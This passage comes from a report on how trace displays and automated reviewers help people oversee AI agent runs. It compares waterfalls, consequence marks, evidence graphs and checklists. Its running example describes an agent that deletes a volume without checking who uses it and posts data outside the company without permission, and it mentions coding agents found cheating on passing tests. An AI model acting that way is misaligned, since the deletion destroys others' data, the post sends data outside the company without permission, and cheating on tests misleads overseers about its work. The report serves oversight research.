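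The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 attempts:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---:|
| Did something to check the code beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five attempts, participants had evidence of the defect on screen but didn't realise what it meant.

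People did better in the second round because their checks improved. The share of attempts that included an extra check was about 92% in both rounds. The share with a check specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%, though this increase could be due to chance. The share in which the participant recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Programming skill seems to have helped too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone reviewing the example run may therefore benefit more from knowing about storage volumes than from having read many agent traces.

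### Signs that a reviewer is paying attention

A company might want to know whether its reviewers are really examining runs or just approving them. Dissanayake and colleagues measured several possible signs.

Time spent was the most informative measure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But anyone who finds a defect then has to repair the code and test it again, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers spend longer would help them catch more.

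When people fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, so a system that measures engagement by counting clicks and keystrokes could rate the more careful reviewer as less engaged.

Eye movements didn't reliably indicate whether participants had fixed a defect. Smart glasses recorded an average of 147 fixations a minute when participants fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure either.

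Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time, but the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before they saw a visible failure in a round and 40% afterwards.

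If the effect is real, reviewers could miss harmful agent runs. When most runs are fine, a harmful one will usually follow a fine one, so the reviewer may already have relaxed. The example run contains no error that would make the reviewer alert again.

This experiment tested how people judge code, not how they read a trace. It is mainly relevant to success markers. A green "completed" label on the deletion in the example run would show only that the tool ran, but it could reassure a reviewer in the same way as the passing checks.

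### Displays that helped people find faults

How a run is displayed can make a large difference. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as icons joined by arrows. An icon's size shows how long the step took, and its opacity shows how many tokens the step used. Failed steps are red.

Twenty people each saw ten excerpts from real coding sessions, five in VibeTrace and five as terminal logs from the coding agent OpenCode. For each excerpt, they answered a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it.

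| | VibeTrace | Terminal logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s |

This is good evidence that a structured picture can work better than a raw log, even when the picture shows durations. It doesn't show that the durations helped, because VibeTrace also grouped the steps, added icons and arrows, and coloured the failures. A version with icons of equal size might have worked just as well.

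The questions also made the job easier than ordinary oversight. Asking people where the error is reveals that there is one, and multiple-choice answers narrow the search. Participants in the aquarium study, by contrast, had to work out whether anything was wrong.

VibeTrace would show the tests in the example run as the largest icon. The deletion's icon would be small, probably faint, and not red. The published results don't show whether people would notice the deletion.

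Two examples from a separate trial with eight experienced users show the difference between diagnosing a failure and judging a decision. In the first, an agent failed to produce a web page, and the user clicked on three red steps. One was red because of a harmless limit on web searches, and the other two because the agent had no tool for writing files, which explained the missing page.

In the other example, an agent chose the visual style of an application without asking the user. The step wasn't a failure, and the user objected only after the agent had delivered the application. The trace then let the user return to the step before development began and start again from there. But the user noticed the problem in the finished product, and an agent's harmful side effects may never appear there.

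Other displays have helped people find skipped steps. *DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises a run at three levels: the plan, the actions that carry it out, and the individual operations. Twelve people examined failed runs for up to 20 minutes each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with logs. The advantage was clearest for poor plans and for planned actions that the agent had skipped. One participant said they had never realised that agents could skip tasks.

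There was no answer key, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms. All three people who examined a case named the same failure 58% of the time with the tool, compared with 20% with the logs. That is encouraging, but the tool also labelled steps as failed, so people may have agreed because they followed the same labels. Confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of accuracy given the results of the aquarium researchers' third study.

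A reviewer who compares an agent's actions with its plan can also miss a step that the plan left out. If the agent in the example run never planned to look up the volume's owner, its actions would match its plan.

Seeing what each step changed can help people catch faults that a success message hides. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that summarizes each event in one sentence and shows how the code changed after each tool call. Six people used the debugger and six used log files, but the researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew the agents. Two tasks involved finding a bug in the agent's own program, and the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the log group.

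In one of these tasks, the log contained a tool's message that it had edited a file, but the debugger showed that the code had not changed. A similar view of the example run would list the volumes before and after step 4, so a reviewer could see that one was missing even though the deletion took only 0.2 seconds.

The debugger made little difference on a third task, in which people answered 14 questions about what an agent had done. Median scores were 67% with the debugger and 64% with logs. Apparently, one display can make people much better at finding a particular fault even when they understand the run about equally well with either display.

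### Why a reasonable process passes for a right answer

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, half the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. The agent took the steps a sensible person would take.
2. Sensible steps usually lead to a right answer.
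3. So the answer is probably right.

A strange route is a good reason to look more closely, and some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had left out a step they expected. But a wrong answer can also come from a mistake inside a sensible step. The agent was right to look up the aquarium's ticket prices, but it invented one of them.

A reasonable-looking process is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than it seems. Suppose agents produce 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts every answer with a reasonable-looking process will accept 760 right answers and 140 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers is about 16%, only slightly lower than the original 20%.

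People use other shortcuts in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treated test results as guarantees of correct code. Each of these signs is quick to check and often accompanies good work, so people have little reason to stop relying on it until it fails.

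A waterfall could encourage the same mistake. The steps of the example run are in an order a careful engineer might follow, and the wide bar for the tests might make the agent look more thorough. No one has tested whether reviewers react this way.

Some participants found the specification confusing because it hid the process, separating the facts from the steps that produced them. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Reviewers seem to need the process to navigate a run, but also something that makes them question individual steps.

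### The missing test of waterfalls

The closest thing to a direct test is a small study in *XAgen* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025). Eight people tried to improve faulty groups of agents, using either the researchers' tool or raw logs with the commercial product AgentOps, which includes a waterfall view, according to its *dashboard info*.

Participants rated Wang and colleagues' tool higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked its flowchart best. But the researchers didn't count how many errors people found or how long they took. The tool also had an AI judge that pointed out likely problems, so we can't tell from the ratings how a flowchart compares with a waterfall.

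People's liking for a display is weak evidence that it works. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 18 of 20 participants spontaneously called flow diagrams of failed runs extremely helpful or essential. In the aquarium researchers' second study, people using the flowchart correctly judged only 39% of wrong answers. The tasks were different, and participants in the aquarium study didn't much like the flowchart either, but the contrast is a good reason to measure how many errors people find as well as their opinions of the display.

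The *XAgen* team interviewed 12 practitioners, who complained that existing trace tools were hard to learn and that agents carried on after something had gone wrong. They wanted a clear view of what each agent did, with its inputs and outputs, and a way to tell which agent caused a failure. One suggested comparing measures such as delay and number of steps with actual results, which would test whether those measures reflect how well the agent did.

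Experiments on the time-based charts themselves have not examined whether a program should have done what it did. In *EasyView* (2023), users rated flame graphs more effective than tables for analysing a program's performance, and 80.8% of participants made their code faster with the tool. *Design and Evaluation of Scalable Representations of Communication in Gantt Charts* (2021) tested whether people could recognise patterns of communication between parts of a large parallel program.

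*ReTrace* (2025) raises a possible objection to giving every step the same width. One of its displays sizes each phase of a model's reasoning by the number of steps in it, while another makes all phases the same size. The researchers warn that equal sizes may also distort how important each phase seems. This concern is reasonable, because a reader could mistake a trivial step for one as important as a deletion. In an early trial, all four experts read the summaries first and opened only selected parts, so a summary's wording may matter as much as its size.

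In the web agent study, people with the full trace still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, and in the coding tasks, people with the full code left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. A waterfall's bars alone give reviewers less information, so they probably wouldn't be enough to expose such errors. Reviewers' confidence can't show whether they have caught them either. But the VibeTrace results are a reason not to dismiss every display that includes durations.

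None of these studies compared a waterfall with a plain list of the same steps, so they can't establish that the waterfall is worse. They also can't show how often reviewers would miss a consequential action, because the participants were judging wrong answers, faulty code and failed runs, not unauthorised deletions or payments. Reviewers could catch more of those actions than these figures suggest, at least when the row names are clear.

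A direct test would show people the same runs as either a waterfall or a plain list, with the same details available on a click. Some runs would contain a harmful step, either short or long, and others none, so that the researchers could count false alarms. If reviewers caught half the harmful steps with one display and 70% with the other, the researchers would need about 90 independent judgements of harmful runs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 24 per display, the number of wrong answers in the aquarium researchers' third study, the chance would be about 30%.

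## Displays built around steps, evidence and required checks

A waterfall draws longer steps as wider bars because performance engineers wanted to see how long each step took. To help people judge the agent's decisions, a designer could instead give every step the same width, mark the dangerous steps, link each claim to its evidence, or list the checks the agent should have made. Most of these displays need information that isn't in the trace. People or models have to supply it, and many of the displays' weaknesses come from how they do so.

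### Equal and logarithmic widths

The simplest change is to ignore duration:

step width = width of the screen area ÷ number of steps

A logarithmic scale is a compromise that makes each width proportional to log(1 + duration ÷ c), where c is a constant the designer picks. Longer steps are still wider, but by much less. The table shows the example run on a display 1,000 pixels wide, with c set to 0.1 seconds.

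| Step | Waterfall (pixels) | Logarithmic (pixels) | Equal (pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan the work | 60 | 148 | 125 |
| List the volumes | 4 | 68 | 125 |
| Wrongly infer that the volume belongs to staging | 45 | 139 | 125 |
| Delete the volume | 1 | 34 | 125 |
| Run tests | 750 | 226 | 125 |
| Post a log to an outside site | 7.5 | 86 | 125 |
| Read the test log | 100 | 164 | 125 |
| Write the final report | 40 | 136 | 125 |

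With equal widths, the deletion's bar is as wide as the tests' bar and has room for its name. On the logarithmic scale, the deletion is easy to see but still has the narrowest bar, and its width depends on an arbitrary choice of c. If c were one second, the bar would shrink from 34 pixels to 11. People would also misread the durations, because the tests took 750 times as long as the deletion but their bar is less than seven times as wide.

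Both alternatives omit the time axis. The agent posted the log while the tests were running, but a row of bars laid end to end would show the post after the tests. An engineer looking for steps that could run in parallel would still need the waterfall.

Equal widths also fail in long runs. Each step gets 1.7 pixels in a run of 600 steps and a quarter of a pixel in a run of 4,000. A list with one 20-pixel row per step keeps the names readable, but 600 rows would fill more than 13 screens. Grouping steps saves space but can hide important ones. Agent ATO's layout, for example, puts the deletion, the tests and the post in one rectangle.

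### Layouts for reasoning text

*ReTrace* reports a small test comparing equal-sized blocks with a proportional timeline as ways to display the text a model writes as it reasons. A second model divides this text into phases, such as trying a solution and verifying it, and summarises each phase. The reader can open a block, or a phase on the timeline, to see the original text.

The timeline has much the same problem as a waterfall. The researchers acknowledge that long phases can squeeze short but important ones into a small part of the screen. In one text from their study, verification made up 88.3% of the steps, so on a timeline 1,000 pixels wide, the other phases would share 117 pixels.

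Eighteen people each read three texts, one as plain text, one in equal blocks and one on a timeline. With the blocks, 13 people correctly identified the step at which the model became confident of its answer, compared with 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline. This favours the blocks, but with so few people the gap could be due to chance. Nearly everyone correctly judged whether the model's final answer was right (17 with the blocks, 17 with plain text and 16 with the timeline), so the questions were too easy to show whether a layout helps people catch errors.

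Participants rated the workload lower with the blocks than with plain text, and 11 of the 18 liked the blocks best. But the texts were about small puzzles, with no tool calls and nothing an agent could damage.

### Marks for consequential actions

Equal widths make the deletion visible, but also make it look as ordinary as the listing. To separate them, a display could mark actions that are hard to undo or need special privileges:

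| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | List volumes | Infer owner | **Delete volume** | Run tests | **Post log** | Read log | Report |
| | | | ▲ Can't undo | | ▲ Leaves the company | | |

The reasoning behind such marks is common in AI governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action in a long run, and recommends choosing when a human must decide based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that developers should explicitly assign an oversight level to money transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

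To build the marks, a team could first rate each tool by the worst it can do, then adjust the rating for each call based on its arguments, since deleting a temporary file is less serious than deleting a volume. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the arguments, so a team using them could not make that adjustment, and every deletion would get the same mark.

The marked step should also display its arguments without a click. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. Freeing space on staging was a reasonable plan, so a reviewer could find the error only by seeing which volume the agent named.

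A wrong rating can hide a step as effectively as a thin bar does. Without its mark, the deletion above would look just like the listing. Simple rules can easily rate a step wrongly, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. To find runs in which agents had refused part of a cybersecurity task, they searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed refusals that the agents had worded differently.

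A language model could read each command instead, but it would make mistakes. Suppose a team's agents make 100,000 tool calls, 1,000 of them consequential, and the model marks 95% of the consequential calls and 2% of the rest. It would mark 2,930 calls, about a third of them correctly, and miss 50 consequential ones. Reviewers would open many harmless steps and might stop taking the marks seriously, and the 50 missed calls would look safe.

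Marks can also trigger a decision during the run. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor sees the run so far before every irreversible action and either allows the action or replaces it. Under its instructions, needless interventions and missed mistakes both count against it. A team should judge its marks by both kinds of error, since a tool that marked every step would miss nothing but be useless.

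*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) goes further and concludes that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, not better review afterwards. In the study, 16 people used an agent that breaks its spreadsheet work into steps the user can inspect and change, and the paper reports that they caught errors a later review would have missed. The conclusion is convincing for a spreadsheet that one person is watching, but nobody can take part in every decision of a run with thousands of steps. Marks could help choose which decisions to put to a person, but somebody would still have to review the others.

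### Links from claims to evidence

A mark shows a reviewer where to look, but not whether the agent had good grounds for acting. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that builds a graph linking the agent's claims to whatever supports them. A reviewer starts with a statement in the final report and follows the links to files, outputs and tool calls.

LEDGER runs beside the agent, which needs no changes, and works in three layers:

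1. Ordinary code copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into a fixed record.
2. A language model groups closely related records into units, such as a command with its output.
3. The model groups those units into phases of work, such as inspecting, carrying out and validating.

The model also draws six types of links between the units and between the phases. The table's last column shows links it might draw in the example run if the final report states that the agent removed a staging volume and that the tests passed.

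| Link | Meaning | Possible link in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement sets the context for later work | The limit to staging frames the plan |
| Uses | A step takes something as input | The reading step uses the test log |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something | The tests produce the log |
| Informs | A result shapes a later decision | The list of volumes informs the inference |
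| Checked by | A later step validates a change | The deletion is checked by the tests |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or decision | The list supports the claim that the volume was staging's |

The last two links in this graph would be wrong, even though the graph would look complete, with a check on the deletion and support for the claim. Passing tests can't show whose volume the agent deleted, and the list showed only that the volume existed. A reviewer who opened the list would find no owner on it, but one who only checked that the links existed would be more misled than by a waterfall, which doesn't show what evidence supports a claim.

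Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's groupings and links "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they keep the original records one click away. They suggest replacing inferred links with recorded facts where possible, such as which files a command read, and drawing inferred and recorded links differently. They also propose emphasising unsupported claims and unchecked results, which would help a reviewer of the example run more than a dense display of links.

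Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but did not test whether it helps reviewers. In one session, a coding agent added a function to a program library, and its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and tested again. A reviewer can use the graph to see these two stages of work, which are not visible in the finished code, and which behaviour each test covered. Neither session contained a harmful action for the graph to expose.

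### Graphs of thought, action and result

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for agents that fix software bugs. The tool splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and users label the links between these parts themselves. When a test fails, for example, the link to the next thought is "Informative" if the thought uses the failure to plan a repair, "Misinterpretation" if it draws a wrong conclusion from the failure, and "No influence" if the agent ignores the result.

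In the example run, the link from the list of volumes to the agent's inference would be labelled a misinterpretation. TraceView can filter a graph to show only negative links, so this one would stand out even though the inference was an ordinary nine-second step. But somebody would already have had to compare the list with the inference to choose that label, so the graph is better for recording and sharing a judgement than for making it.

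Labelling is also slow. TraceView offers one type of link within each step and four between neighbouring steps, so a run of n steps can have up to 5n − 4 links, or 196 for 40 steps and 2,996 for 600. Sajadi and colleagues note that two researchers had earlier labelled about 14,000 pairs in 120 runs by hand, and that the initial labelling took months.

TraceView's restriction to neighbouring steps keeps labelling manageable but leaves out some important errors. In the film-counting case from *DeFA*, one agent retrieved the ranking at step 12 and another misread it at step 16. TraceView would probably not offer that pair for labelling, but LEDGER can link steps however far apart they are.

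Five researchers tried TraceView and answered a survey. They gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs and for making a run easier to scan. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Sajadi and colleagues wanted feedback on the design and did not measure whether TraceView helped people find more errors.

### Checklists with gaps

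The missing look-up still has no place in any of these displays, because there is no step to widen, mark or link. A checklist can show it, because the list comes from what the situation required and not from what the agent did. For the example run it might look like this:

| Action | Required beforehand | Found in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume (step 4) | Look up who uses it | **Nothing** |
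| Post the log (step 6) | Get permission to send data outside the company | **Nothing** |
| Write the final report (step 8) | Run the tests after the last change | Step 5 |

Conformance-checking software can fill in the last column. The list also stays short when the run is long. A run with 4,000 steps and three consequential actions might need only a dozen items, which a person can read in a minute.

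Besides a tick for a completed check and a gap for a missing one, the display should have a third state for checks that the software can't confirm. For example, if the agent looked up a volume but the trace didn't record which one, the display should show "unknown", because a tick could give false reassurance and a gap could raise a false alarm.

Whoever writes the requirements will think of ordinary dangers more readily than unusual ones. Also, if the software lists requirements only for actions it has marked as consequential, a deletion it failed to mark gets no checklist, and the page doesn't show that one is missing.

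No published experiment seems to have tested such a checklist on people reviewing agent runs. In the closest one, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of requirements and assumptions, which didn't make people meaningfully more accurate. That display listed what a correct answer needed, not what the agent should have done before acting, so a list of missing steps might do better or worse.

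### Automated reviewers that point to suspect steps

The displays so far leave most of the reading to a person. Automated reviewers read the run and flag the parts a person should look at. A current example is *Docent*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, which describes it in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026). A query step selects runs from a database, and a reading step gives each one to a language model with a written question. The model's claims come with citations to the material it read, and the user can inspect every query and prompt.

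In a demonstration, Transluce selected 200 coding runs that had passed their tests and asked a model to flag cheating. This turned up cases in about 15 minutes. A team that reads only failed runs would miss these cases. A team could likewise select every run that called `delete_volume` and ask whether the agent had established who used the volume.

Such tools are attractive because one transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used similar tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

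The tools can also report problems that don't exist. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to produce a difference even when there is no valid one. Dubois and colleagues found that models sometimes report content that is clearly not in the log. They recommend making models cite the relevant lines and retesting the whole setup whenever the model changes. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer, likewise found that the choice of scanning model mattered. The example run would probably pass that check, because deleting the volume was consistent with the agent's false belief about it.

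A tool may do better to highlight a stretch of the run than a single step. On the Who&When collection, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact faulty step far more often than a single reading by the same model, but the two came within three steps of it almost equally often (71.7% and 68.5%). A highlight seven steps wide would therefore include the error in about seven runs out of ten with either method. This is less useful in short runs, where seven steps may be most of the run.

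Those tests concern failed runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets a task closer to oversight: monitors must find consequential choices that the agent didn't raise with the user, along with the evidence for them. These include assumptions made when the instructions were incomplete, like the agent's guess about the volume.

The way a run is presented affects automated reviewers too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, with the evidence for any error always visible. The models caught nearly all the errors, however detailed the accompanying account of the work was. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five models were barely affected by the level of detail. Labelling each customer review with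 the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false alarms. Linking evidence to what it concerns can therefore help models as well as people.

### Do people find more with an automated reviewer?

The best evidence that they do comes from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026). Queen, Ciucă and colleagues planted errors in a research report written by an AI system and gave eight people up to an hour to find them. Four people had the report and the code. The other four also had the saved record of the research and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

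| | Report and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is very large, but it doesn't isolate the audit agent's contribution, because some planted errors misrepresented the research logs and only the second group had those logs. The 19 other problems that group reported may have been real errors or false alarms.

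The reviewers also questioned the tool's claims. In one session, the audit agent flagged two numbers as inconsistent, then withdrew the flag after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the report. The numbers measured different things, so a reviewer who accepted the flag would have reported an error that didn't exist.

In a separate test without people, Queen and colleagues found that the organisation of the record affected how many false claims automated auditors caught. Three auditors all missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

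### When reviewers look only at the marks

A display that marks certain steps also suggests that the others are safe. If reviewers open only the marked steps, they will miss any problems the tool failed to mark. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading some of the cases that a scanner didn't flag, to measure what it misses.

In the earlier example, opening 200 of the 97,070 unmarked calls at random would give only a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 consequential ones. A team could learn more by planting harmful steps in test runs, as Queen and colleagues planted errors in the report, and counting how many the tool marks and how many the reviewers catch. The team would then know if its reviewers were missing obvious cases, though planted steps may be easier to spot than real ones.

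### One trace, several displays

A team can use several displays of the same trace. An engineer can open the waterfall to find out why a run took 200 seconds, while a reviewer opens the checklist for the same run. The displays differ in how much data they need beyond the names, order and times of the steps.

| Display | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Waterfall, logarithmic or equal widths | Nothing |
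| Consequence marks | Ratings of what each tool can do, and preferably the arguments |
| Checklist | A list of required checks, and often the arguments and results |
| Thought-action-result graph | Reasoning text, results, and labels for the links |
| Evidence graph | Messages, outputs and files, and a model to link them |
| Automated reviewer | The text of the run, a written question, and a model to read it |

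Current products already combine some of these. Laminar and LangSmith offer transcript and trajectory views alongside their timelines. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* describes a record that users read turn by turn as a conversation, with token use, latency and errors alongside. Redpanda also has filters for tool calls, errors and anything slower than five seconds. In the example run, the filter for tool calls would leave four steps, including the deletion and the post, but the filter for slow steps would hide both of those steps. If the team stored a consequence rating on each span, it could add a filter for dangerous actions without changing the waterfall.

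A reviewer in a hurry may look only at the display that opens first, so a product meant for oversight should open on the marked actions and missing checks, and keep the timeline one click away. The extra displays depend on what the software saved. Redpanda lets a team record only metadata, which preserves the structure of a conversation but not its content. A waterfall would still work with that record, but an evidence graph would have almost nothing to link.
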